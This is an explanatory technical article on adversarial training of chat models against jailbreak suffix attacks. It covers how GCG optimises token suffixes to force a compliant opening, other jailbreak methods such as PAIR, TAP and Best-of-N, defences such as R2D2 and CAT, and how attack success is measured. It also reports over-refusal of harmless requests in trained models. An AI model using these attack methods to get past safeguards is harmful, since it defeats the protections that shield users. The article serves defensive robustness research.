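# Low-cost adversarial training of chat models against automated suffix attacks: R2D2, its successors and their measured robustness

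## Suffix attacks, adversarial training and how success is measured

A suffix attack makes a chat model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker appends a short string of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text, to the request. A program finds the string by optimisation, and it usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness from the model itself. During fine-tuning, the developer generates attacks against the current version of the model and trains it to refuse them. This is computationally demanding, since one suffix can take many minutes of computing and training may need thousands. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which reduced the computation enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one eight-GPU server, and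 later methods needed even less.

### Where refusals come from

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it to refuse, either by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals or by collecting comparisons between answers and adjusting the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Neither method reliably erases what the model learned earlier, so the model can usually still produce the harmful answer, but with lower probability.

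*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training changes the output probabilities of Llama and Gemma models far more over the first few tokens of an answer than later on. As further evidence, it reports that a model without safety training gives fewer harmful answers when it is made to begin with a refusal phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but bases this on the 2024 result.

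So an attacker mainly needs to force a compliant opening. An attacker with only a chat window has to guess at wordings, but one with the weights can compute the exact probability of any opening, and the gradient, which estimates how that probability would move if a given input token changed. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that someone with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away without needing a suffix.

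Suffixes still matter because they transfer to models they weren't optimised on. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, optimised suffixes on small open models and tested them on commercial ones. The suffixes worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

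Zou and colleagues called their search Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It starts from a target: an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. Write $x$ for the request together with the suffix, $t_1,\dots,t_H$ for the tokens of the target opening, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. The loss is the negative log-probability of the opening:

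$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCG}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

A lower loss means the compliant opening is more probable. The loss covers only the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, which makes targeting one of them of little use, and a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. The opening also restates the request, because if the target were only a word of agreement, the search could settle on a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless.

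Each round of the search has two stages. First, the program uses the gradient to shortlist, for each position in the suffix, the replacement tokens that look most likely to lower the loss. These are only estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a token is a larger change. The program then draws a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest true loss for the next round.

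An older method, *AutoPrompt* (2020), used almost the same search as GCG to find trigger tokens for classification tasks, but it picked one position in advance and considered swaps only there. When Zou and colleagues tested both methods on the open model Vicuna, GCG made it produce the exact target string for 88% of requests, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

GCG is still used to measure robustness. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss and treats GCG as the representative token-level attack. Jain and colleagues used a 20-token suffix and 500 rounds in 2023, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same settings.

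The attack is slow, however. Mazeika and colleagues report that it takes 20 minutes per test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. At that rate, attacking one model once on each of 400 requests takes about 133 GPU-hours. This is manageable for evaluation but much less practical for training. A short training run of 500 updates, with eight attacked prompts in each, would need 4,000 new suffixes and more than 1,300 GPU-hours, nearly all of them spent generating the suffixes.

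### Training against the worst case

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the classifier's loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem the defender chooses weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under that change. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes that the attacker may make, and every claim of robustness applies only to those changes. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by at most a small fixed amount.

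Their inner problem turned out to be manageable. They took repeated gradient steps, pulling the image back into the allowed set after each one, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. Restarting from 100,000 random points gave very similar final losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that a gradient-based attacker will not find anything much worse than the examples the model was trained on.

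For chat models, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, restate the problem with a different attacker. The prompt is $x$, the refusal is $y$, and the attacker aims at one particular harmful continuation $\hat{y}$. Training minimises a loss that favours $y$ over $\hat{y}$ on the attacked prompt $x \oplus \delta^*$, where $\oplus$ means appending and

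$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{V}^m} \; -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x \oplus \delta)$$

The allowed set $\mathcal{V}^m$ contains every sequence of $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. With 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, and a suffix of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ candidates. The search is hard because tokens are discrete, not just because the set is large, since an image also has an enormous number of neighbours. Pixel values are close to continuous, so a gradient step from one image gives another usable image. There are no valid inputs between two tokens, so the attacker has to test swaps one by one. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations are enough for an attack in vision, and estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation.

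A second difference is that a suffix does not have to look innocent or keep its meaning, so only the computing budget limits the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training here restricts what the model will output at all, whereas in vision it smooths the model's behaviour around each input. Because the search is limited by compute, a high GCG loss on a trained model could mean either that no working suffix exists or that the search failed to find one within its budget.

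### A first attempt with fixed prompts

Jain and colleagues left out the inner search to save computation. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions, but replaced 20% of the samples with human-written harmful prompts from an earlier red-teaming project, each paired with a stock refusal as the correct answer. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, with and without a GCG suffix, and used AlpacaEval to measure general answer quality.

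| Training | Success, no suffix | Success, with suffix | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca data only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| Alpaca data with harmful prompts mixed in | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Finished Alpaca model, 500 more steps with the mix | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The defence did almost nothing against the suffix, but this result is limited because the models rarely refused even plain requests. The starting model complied with 95% of harmful requests without any attack, and the best trained version still complied with 89%, so the experiment could not show whether refusals survive a suffix. It is good evidence that a small amount of training on human-written prompts is not enough, and weaker evidence about static training in general.

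A second variant also lowered the probability of the dataset's harmful answer. With 20% harmful prompts, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". At 10% and even 5%, it repeated a single token. R2D2 and its successors use a training term with the same purpose, so models trained with them risk the same kind of collapse.

### Attack success rate and HarmBench

The usual score for attacks and defences alike is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a behaviour $y$, an attack $g$ and a target model $f$ as

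$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i), y\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test cases that the attack produced, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer of $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Lower means more robust. When a study runs several attacks, it may also give a worst-case ASR, the share of behaviours for which at least one of them succeeds.

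The formula leaves much open, and HarmBench is an attempt to settle it. The benchmark has 400 text behaviours and 110 that involve images. Of the text behaviours, 200 are standard (self-contained harmful requests), 100 are contextual (requests that come with a background passage and refer to it) and 100 are copyright (requests for copyrighted text). Developers may tune on 80 of the text behaviours and must leave the other 320 for testing.

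Every model generates 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Fixing the length matters, since Mazeika and colleagues found that output length alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the string-matching judges of earlier papers.

For standard and contextual behaviours, the judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the code contains errors, so that a weak model is not mistaken for a safe one. It matched human labels on 93.2% of the benchmark's own labelled answers, against 69.9% for a check that mainly looks for refusal phrases. For copyright behaviours, a stricter judge compares hashes of the output with hashes of the original and counts a success only if the protected text appears. This lowers the overall average. The ASR of GCG on Vicuna 7B is 90.0% on the standard behaviours and 65.5% on all 400, so a HarmBench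 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which subset it covers.

### Other attacks and benchmarks

GCG and AutoPrompt both search for suffixes token by token. Several attacks that work differently recur in evaluations of trained models:

- **AutoDAN**: *AutoDAN* (2023) evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, starting from handwritten ones.
- **PAIR**: in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failed attempt.
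- **TAP**: *Tree of Attacks* (2023) extends PAIR by branching into several rewrites at once and pruning the poor ones.
- **PAP**: *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) rewords requests with persuasion techniques from social science.
- **Best-of-N**: *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) makes many random small alterations to a prompt and samples an answer to each until one succeeds.
- **Inpainting**: *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) fixes the desired answer and has a diffusion language model fill in a prompt likely to lead to it.

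The *XSTest* benchmark (2023) measures over-refusal with safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) introduces StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden prompts with an automated judge that scores how much useful information an answer gives.

### How far the judge and the number of attempts move the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a low-resource language such as Zulu scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a Qwen3 model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. In many of the supposed successes on Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. GCG's ASR on Vicuna also fell,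 from 90% by refusal phrases to 34% by the StrongREJECT criteria.

Better judges exist, but measurements of their accuracy vary widely. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six on 400 human-labelled answers, some of them to GCG attacks. HarmBench's judge was right 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT's 89.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that four judges, including HarmBench's, were only slightly better than chance on average. Much of the gap probably arises because the second study's labels cover only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

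This is a problem for well-defended models, because nearly all their answers are refusals and the few that a judge flags are the kind that judges often misclassify. The best judge in Mu's test flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. Plain refusals are easier to judge than the answers in that test set, so the real error rate is probably lower, but a difference between 2% and 5% ASR may well be noise from the judge.

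The number of attempts matters as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of $p = 0.01$, where 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two ASRs are comparable if both estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures it accurately. A best-of-90 score and a single-shot score estimate different quantities, so they are not comparable even if the judge is accurate.

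HarmBench avoids the problem by taking one deterministic answer per test case. Users of a deployed model generally get sampled answers and can ask again. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests, with no attack, at an ordinary sampling temperature. The judge using StrongREJECT criteria found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests.

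## Training against a stored pool of suffixes: the R2D2 procedure

R2D2 avoids most of GCG's computation by keeping its suffixes from one training update to the next. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so a suffix that worked against the previous version of the model is probably close to one that works against the current version, and a few more rounds of search may be enough to find it.

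Mazeika and colleagues therefore keep a pool of suffixes throughout training and improve some of them before each update. A concurrent method they mention generated new attacks only four times during training.

### Origin in "free" adversarial training

The stored pool comes from "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). The standard method for images runs several forward and backward passes to build an attack before each weight update. In the free method, each backward pass supplies the gradients for both the image perturbation and the weights, and the program repeats this several times on the same batch of images (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025). The perturbation then carries over to the next batch instead of starting again from zero (*Fast is better than free*, 2020).

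In one experiment in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, raising the number of repeats from two to eight increased the classifier's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 15.4% to 25.9% but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images from 69.2% to 62.1%. Training took about 13 hours in both cases.

R2D2 uses only the carry-over. It can't share the backward pass in the same way, because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps and then has to test them. The weights also need their own gradient, since R2D2 trains them on different losses from the one the attack minimises.

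R2D2 also carries perturbations over differently from free training. In free training, the perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for a different set of images. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the paper did not justify or ablate this choice, and asked whether it pushed the attack towards a single universal perturbation. R2D2 stores each suffix with its own request, so the search resumes on the same problem with a slightly newer model. This is closer to the method in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020), which reuses gradient information across epochs rather than replaying one batch. R2D2's warm start is therefore easier to justify, but Mazeika and colleagues reported no comparison with other pool sizes or reset rates, so the pool's contribution is unknown.

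### The algorithm step by step

The pool holds $N$ test cases $(x_i, t_i)$. As before, $x_i$ is a harmful request with its current suffix and $t_i$ is the compliant opening that the attack aims for. Each of the $M$ training iterations then runs as follows:

1. Draw $n$ test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run $m$ rounds of GCG on each of them against the current weights, and keep the improved suffixes in the pool.
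3. Compute the away loss and the toward loss on the improved test cases.
4. Compute an ordinary supervised loss on a batch of harmless conversations.
5. Update the weights to lower the sum of the three losses.
6. After every $L$ updates, reset a random $K$ percent of the pool, so that the search for those suffixes starts over.

The resets are meant to make the suffixes more varied. Without them, GCG would keep adjusting the same 180 or so strings for the whole run, and the model could learn to recognise those strings without becoming robust to new ones.

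The first two losses have opposite aims. The away loss makes the harmful opening less probable, and the toward loss makes one fixed refusal string, $t_{\text{refusal}}$, more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The published algorithm adds the three terms without weights, but Xhonneux and colleagues weight the away and toward losses at 0.5 each and the supervised loss at 1, and attribute these values to HarmBench. The correct weights for reproducing the method are therefore unsettled.

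R2D2 departs slightly from the min-max problem of standard adversarial training, in which the attacker raises the same loss that the defender lowers. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the harmful opening probable, which directly opposes the away loss, but not for one that makes the refusal improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues, whose method has the same mismatch, suggest running a separate attack for each loss, but they left this for future work because it would add computation.

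### Published settings

Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which has had no chat training, rather than from Zephyr, a finished chat model made from the same base. They built on Zephyr's training code and called the result Zephyr 7B + R2D2. Zephyr serves as the comparison because the two models share a base and much of their training code.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
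|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 500 | Number of weight updates |
| $N$ | 180 | Test cases in the pool |
| $n$ | 8 | Test cases attacked before each update |
| $m$ | 5 | GCG rounds per test case each time it is drawn |
| $K$ | 20 | Percentage of the pool that each reset replaces |
| $L$ | 50 | Weight updates between resets |
| Supervised data | UltraChat | Harmless conversations that teach and preserve chat ability |

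The main reduction in compute comes from setting $m$ to five GCG rounds per test case. If each suffix needed 500 rounds from scratch, 500 updates with eight test cases each would take 2 million rounds. With five, they take 20,000, so the whole run fits into 16 hours on eight A100s.

The other settings determine how strong the attacks in the pool become. Over the run, the program draws $500 \times 8 = 4{,}000$ test cases, or about 22 for each of the pool's 180 slots. At five GCG rounds per draw, a slot that is never reset receives about 111 rounds. The model goes through an average of 22 or 23 updates between draws of the same slot, so the five rounds have to make up for all of those changes.

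Resets lower these numbers. Each reset replaces 36 test cases, and any given test case has an 80% chance of being kept. Nine resets happen before the last update, so only about 13% of the slots continue the same search from start to finish. At the end of training, the average suffix has received about 50 rounds since its last reset, a tenth of a full 500-round search.

### How many test cases per update?

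These figures assume that $n = 8$ is the total across all eight GPUs. Training code often sets a batch size per GPU, and Mazeika and colleagues do not say which they mean. Xhonneux and colleagues assume 2,000 updates and cite the HarmBench code repository for a batch of 256 examples, of which they count 32 as harmful and 224 as harmless. Neither count matches the published settings on either reading.

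| Reading | Test cases per update | Updates | Draws per slot | GCG rounds per slot, ignoring resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in total | 8 | 500 | 22 | 111 |
| Eight on each of eight GPUs | 64 | 500 | 178 | 889 |
| Figures used by Xhonneux and colleagues | 32 | 2,000 | 356 | 1,778 |

The running time is a clue to whether each update uses eight test cases or 64, but it doesn't settle the question. A GCG test case takes 20 minutes on one A100. If that covers 500 rounds, each round takes 2.4 seconds. Eight test cases per update would then need less than two hours of attack time on the eight-GPU server, and 64 would need about 13 hours, much closer to the reported 16. But Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update with their batch at 1,568 seconds on one A100, or nearly 10 seconds per round. At that speed, eight test cases would take about 7 hours and 64 more than 50.

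On the smallest count, the model trained mostly on half-finished attacks, and any resistance to a full GCG search had to generalise from them. If the true number is 64, the average suffix had received about 400 rounds by the end of training, nearly as many as a full search uses. A replication that copies "$n = 8$" without checking how its own code counts the batch could train against attacks eight times weaker or stronger than the original's.

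### How the away loss behaves

The away loss has a similar ambiguity. As written, it uses the probability of the whole harmful opening, which is the product of its token probabilities and can be small even when the attack has succeeded.

Suppose the opening has 20 tokens and the suffix raises the probability of each to 0.9. The probability of the whole string is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the away loss is only $-\log(0.88) \approx 0.13$. But HarmBench's deterministic decoding would pick each of these tokens, so the model would produce the harmful opening every time.

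The gradient shows how strongly the loss acts on the weights. Writing $p$ for the probability of the whole opening,

$$\nabla_\theta \big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

At $p = 0.12$, the factor in front is only 0.14, and it shrinks along with $p$. The alternative is to apply the same formula to each token and average the results. If each token has probability 0.9, the loss is 2.3 and each token's factor is 9 before averaging. The table compares both versions, and a third that uses the plain log-probability, for a 20-token opening.

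| Probability of each token | Probability of whole opening | Away loss, whole opening | Away loss, average per token | Plain log-probability, $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.70 | 4.61 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.30 | −2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.92 | −10.2 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-20}$ | 0.11 | −46.1 |

The problem is clearest in the row for 0.6, where each harmful token is still more probable than all the others combined. The model therefore still complies, but the whole-string away loss has practically vanished. The per-token loss keeps lowering each token's probability until the token is improbable.

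Published descriptions do not settle which version R2D2 uses. The HarmBench paper gives the formula for the whole string. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) follows HarmBench in two experiments, but writes the loss for a whole answer in refusal training and token by token when removing knowledge from a model. The per-token version seems more likely to work as an away loss, but this mathematical argument does not show which version the released code uses.

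If R2D2 does use the whole string, most of the protection must come from the toward loss, which weakens the attack even when the away loss contributes almost nothing. When the first token of the harmful opening has a probability of 0.9, a refusal that starts with a different token can have a probability of at most 0.1, so the toward loss is at least 2.3. Raising the probability of the refusal's first token takes probability away from the alternatives, including the first token of the harmful opening.

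### The plain log-probability alternative

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the away term in CAT, their continuous adversarial training method, with the log-probability of the harmful opening, $\log p_\theta(t \mid x)$, which training minimises. The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is then always 1, so training pushes the log-probability down with the same weight however improbable the opening has become.

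Their reason was experimental: the $\log(1-p)$ version gave a considerably worse trade-off, and they could not find a model trained with it that was robust and still useful. This is evidence against the version in their setting, where the attacker perturbs the numerical representations of the tokens, but not in general. Mazeika and colleagues used it to train a model that resists GCG, and Sheshadri and colleagues obtained robust models by using it with perturbations of the model's internal activations. Differences between whole-string and per-token implementations might explain part of the disagreement.

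The plain version has the opposite weakness of having no lower limit, so training can always reduce the total loss by making an already improbable answer even less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away term dominated training in early experiments, and the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They added a cut-off, usually at −5, below which the term has almost no further effect. If the term covers the whole opening, −5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%.

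The cut-off makes the two versions more alike, since both now stop lowering the harmful opening's probability once it is small enough. However, the whole-string $\log(1-p)$ loss fades while the model may still comply, whereas the plain version keeps its full strength down to a threshold that the developer chooses. This makes the plain version easier to control but adds one more setting to tune.

### Why the supervised loss is necessary

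A model that gives the same refusal to every prompt would have zero loss on the first two terms, because it assigns a probability of 1 to the refusal and 0 to the harmful opening. Every test case in the pool contains a harmful request, so training on the pool does not penalize the model for refusing harmless ones. Jain and colleagues had earlier trained a model with a similar term, and it collapsed in a related way.

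The supervised loss removes this solution because each update also trains the model to predict the answers in ordinary UltraChat conversations, and a constant refusal predicts them badly. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 needed this term to avoid refusing everything. They count 224 harmless and 32 harmful examples per batch, and they used the same seven-to-one ratio in their own method. However, the supervised loss only covers requests that resemble UltraChat's, and the finished R2D2 model still refused many harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones.

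R2D2 starts from a base model, so its supervised loss also has to teach the model to chat. If a developer starts from a finished chat model instead, training on UltraChat could pull a good model towards the quality of the dataset. For their experiments with Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tried penalising the difference (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the old and new models' output probabilities on harmless conversations. This trains the model to keep its own behaviour instead of copying the dataset's answers. They found that the penalty generally preserved the abilities of more capable models better than the supervised loss did, which makes it the more sensible choice when the starting model is already good.

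### GCG loss against the trained model

Mazeika and colleagues plotted GCG's loss and success rate against the number of search steps for Zephyr trained with and without R2D2. Against the R2D2 model, GCG could not reach a low loss and succeeded much less often.

This is a useful check because the search starts fresh against the final weights. A model that had only learned to recognise the 180 strings in the pool should have failed against a newly optimised suffix. If the smallest count of test cases per update is right, the result is even more impressive, because the model withstands searches much longer than those that produced most of its training examples.

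But the curves measure almost exactly what R2D2 trains for. GCG is designed to lower $-\log p$ for a given compliant opening, and the away loss raises the same quantity. A high value shows that the search failed to force that opening, but not whether another wording, or a harmful answer that starts differently, would be easier to reach. The success rate is better evidence here because the judge evaluates the full answer, whatever its opening.

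The search may also fail because training has made the gradients less informative, even though working suffixes still exist. One test for this is to let an attacker change the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this test on their own models and drove the loss to zero on all of them, so the gradients still led to the harmful answer when the attacker had enough freedom. Mazeika and colleagues report no such test for R2D2.

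### Combining R2D2 with latent perturbations

R2D2 attacks only the input text, so an obvious extension is to also perturb the model's internal activations in the same training run. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this while using R2D2 as a baseline on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They report that training became unstable but don't give a cause, and they left the combination for future work.

Training succeeded when the same activation perturbations were combined with perturbed token embeddings, so adding a second attacker does not always cause problems. The problem could come from how the activation attack interacts with the stored suffixes, or from settings that were not tuned for the combination. Sheshadri and colleagues instead built their main method on embedding and activation perturbations alone, which need neither GCG search nor a stored pool.

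## Cheaper training with perturbed embeddings and activations

GCG is slow because tokens can't change gradually, but the embeddings that represent them inside the model can. An attacker who changes the embeddings can follow the gradient directly and needs only about ten steps per prompt. The altered embeddings generally match no real text, so nobody could type them. Training on them helps against suffixes only if the resistance carries over to real text.

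Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the embeddings in CAT and its variant CAPO. Sheshadri and colleagues also perturb activations, the numbers that the model computes in its later layers, and call this targeted latent adversarial training (LAT). *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFAT, which removes one direction from the activations instead of searching for a perturbation.

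| Method | What changes | How the attack finds the change | Loss on harmful prompts | Protection of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Token embeddings | 10 gradient steps | Toward and away, with cut-offs | Supervised loss |
| CAPO | Token embeddings | 10 gradient steps | Preference loss relative to the original model | No separate term |
| Targeted LAT | Activations at four layers | Gradient steps | Toward and away | Supervised loss or KL penalty |
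| ReFAT | Activations in most layers | Difference between two averages | Toward only | Supervised loss |

### CAT: gradient steps on embeddings

CAT changes the tokens already in the harmful request instead of appending new ones. The attacker adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token, and no $\delta_i$ may be longer than a radius $\epsilon$. With $\hat{y}$ for the harmful continuation and $\alpha$ for the step size, the attack repeats this update 10 times:

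$$\delta^{(s+1)} = \delta^{(s)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^{(s)})\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every number in every embedding moves up or down by $\alpha$. If a vector grows longer than $\epsilon$, the program shortens it to $\epsilon$.

The model then trains on the perturbed request with R2D2's three losses, except that the away loss uses the plain log-probability of $\hat{y}$. The toward and away losses each have a cut-off $c$, below which they nearly stop acting:

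$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' > c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' \le c \end{cases}$$

Xhonneux and colleagues print the formula with the two cases swapped. Read literally, their formula would nearly switch off the losses while the model was still vulnerable, and would set no lower limit on the away loss. The version above matches their description of the cut-off as clamping low values. The cut-off for the toward loss is 0.5, so if that loss covers the whole refusal, training stops raising the refusal's probability once it reaches about 61%.

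CAT does not update the full model. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, on all linear layers, and it stores the frozen weights in 4-bit precision to save memory. All five models use a learning rate of 0.0002, batches of 64 and sequences of up to 256 tokens. Other settings vary:

| Setting | Gemma 2B | Phi-3-Mini | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B |
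|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Away cut-off | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The radius for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini is uncertain because these values come from the paper's list of hyperparameters, while its main text gives 0.1 for both models. Xhonneux and colleagues also say they set the radius relative to the average size of each model's embeddings, but they don't make clear whether the numbers are fractions of that average or absolute lengths.

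The step size may limit the attack before the radius does. Each Zephyr embedding has 4,096 dimensions, so one signed step has length $0.0001 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.0064$, and ten steps can cover at most 0.064. If the radius is in the same units, the attack cannot reach Zephyr's limit of 0.075, so the limit has no effect. Tuning the radius should therefore include checking that the attack can reach it.

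Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, made the radius infinite, so that only the number of steps limited the attack. They also replaced the supervised loss with a KL penalty and dropped the cut-offs, which they found improved robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues had needed the cut-offs to keep models from refusing harmless requests. The KL penalty may make them unnecessary, since it directly penalises changes in the model's answers to harmless prompts.

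### CAPO: a preference loss without harmless data

CAPO keeps CAT's attack but replaces the three losses with one. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training a model to prefer one answer over another without drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself. Writing $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $y$ for the refusal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

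The published equation has an extra minus sign in front of the squared term, which would train the model away from the target.

Rearranging $h$ makes the target easier to understand:

$$h = \big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big] - \big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the trained model's preference for refusing while under attack. The second is the original model's preference with no attack, which is constant for each example. Training aims to make the first exceed the second by $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.25$ this margin is 2, so the target odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the original odds.

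The original model, which serves as the reference, receives the clean prompt. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave both models the perturbed prompt, in a version with the related DPO loss, training became unstable. They suspect that the reference must assign roughly desirable probabilities to the safe answer. The formula supports this. If the attack made the original model favour the harmful answer by 10 units of log-probability, a perturbed reference would make the second bracket −10, and the trained model would reach the target while still favouring the harmful answer by 8.

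CAPO needs no cut-offs because the squared loss also penalises overshooting. Xhonneux and colleagues also left out the utility data, reasoning that IPO implicitly keeps the new model close to the original. But the loss is computed only on harmful requests, so it doesn't directly measure whether harmless answers have changed.

CAPO training used a radius of 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-Mini, with 20 passes over the data. The hyperparameter list gives $\beta = 0.25$ for both models, but the accompanying text gives 0.5 for Phi-3-Mini.

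### Testing the attack, the steps and the radius

To test whether fine-tuning on harmful requests makes a model more robust even without an attack, Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the same preference loss on unperturbed prompts. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one behaviour out of 40 in each case. Training without an attack worked no better with NPO, a preference loss developed to make models forget information. The perturbations were therefore necessary for the gains.

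A single attack step may be enough. In another test on Gemma, training used a one-step attack with a step as long as the radius, and GCG's success rate fell from 70% on the original model to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for the ten-step version. The ten-point gap between the two trained models is only four behaviours, so they are about equally robust on this evidence. The one-step model lost somewhat more general ability, including 2.5 points on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 1.4 for the ten-step model. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only against GCG.

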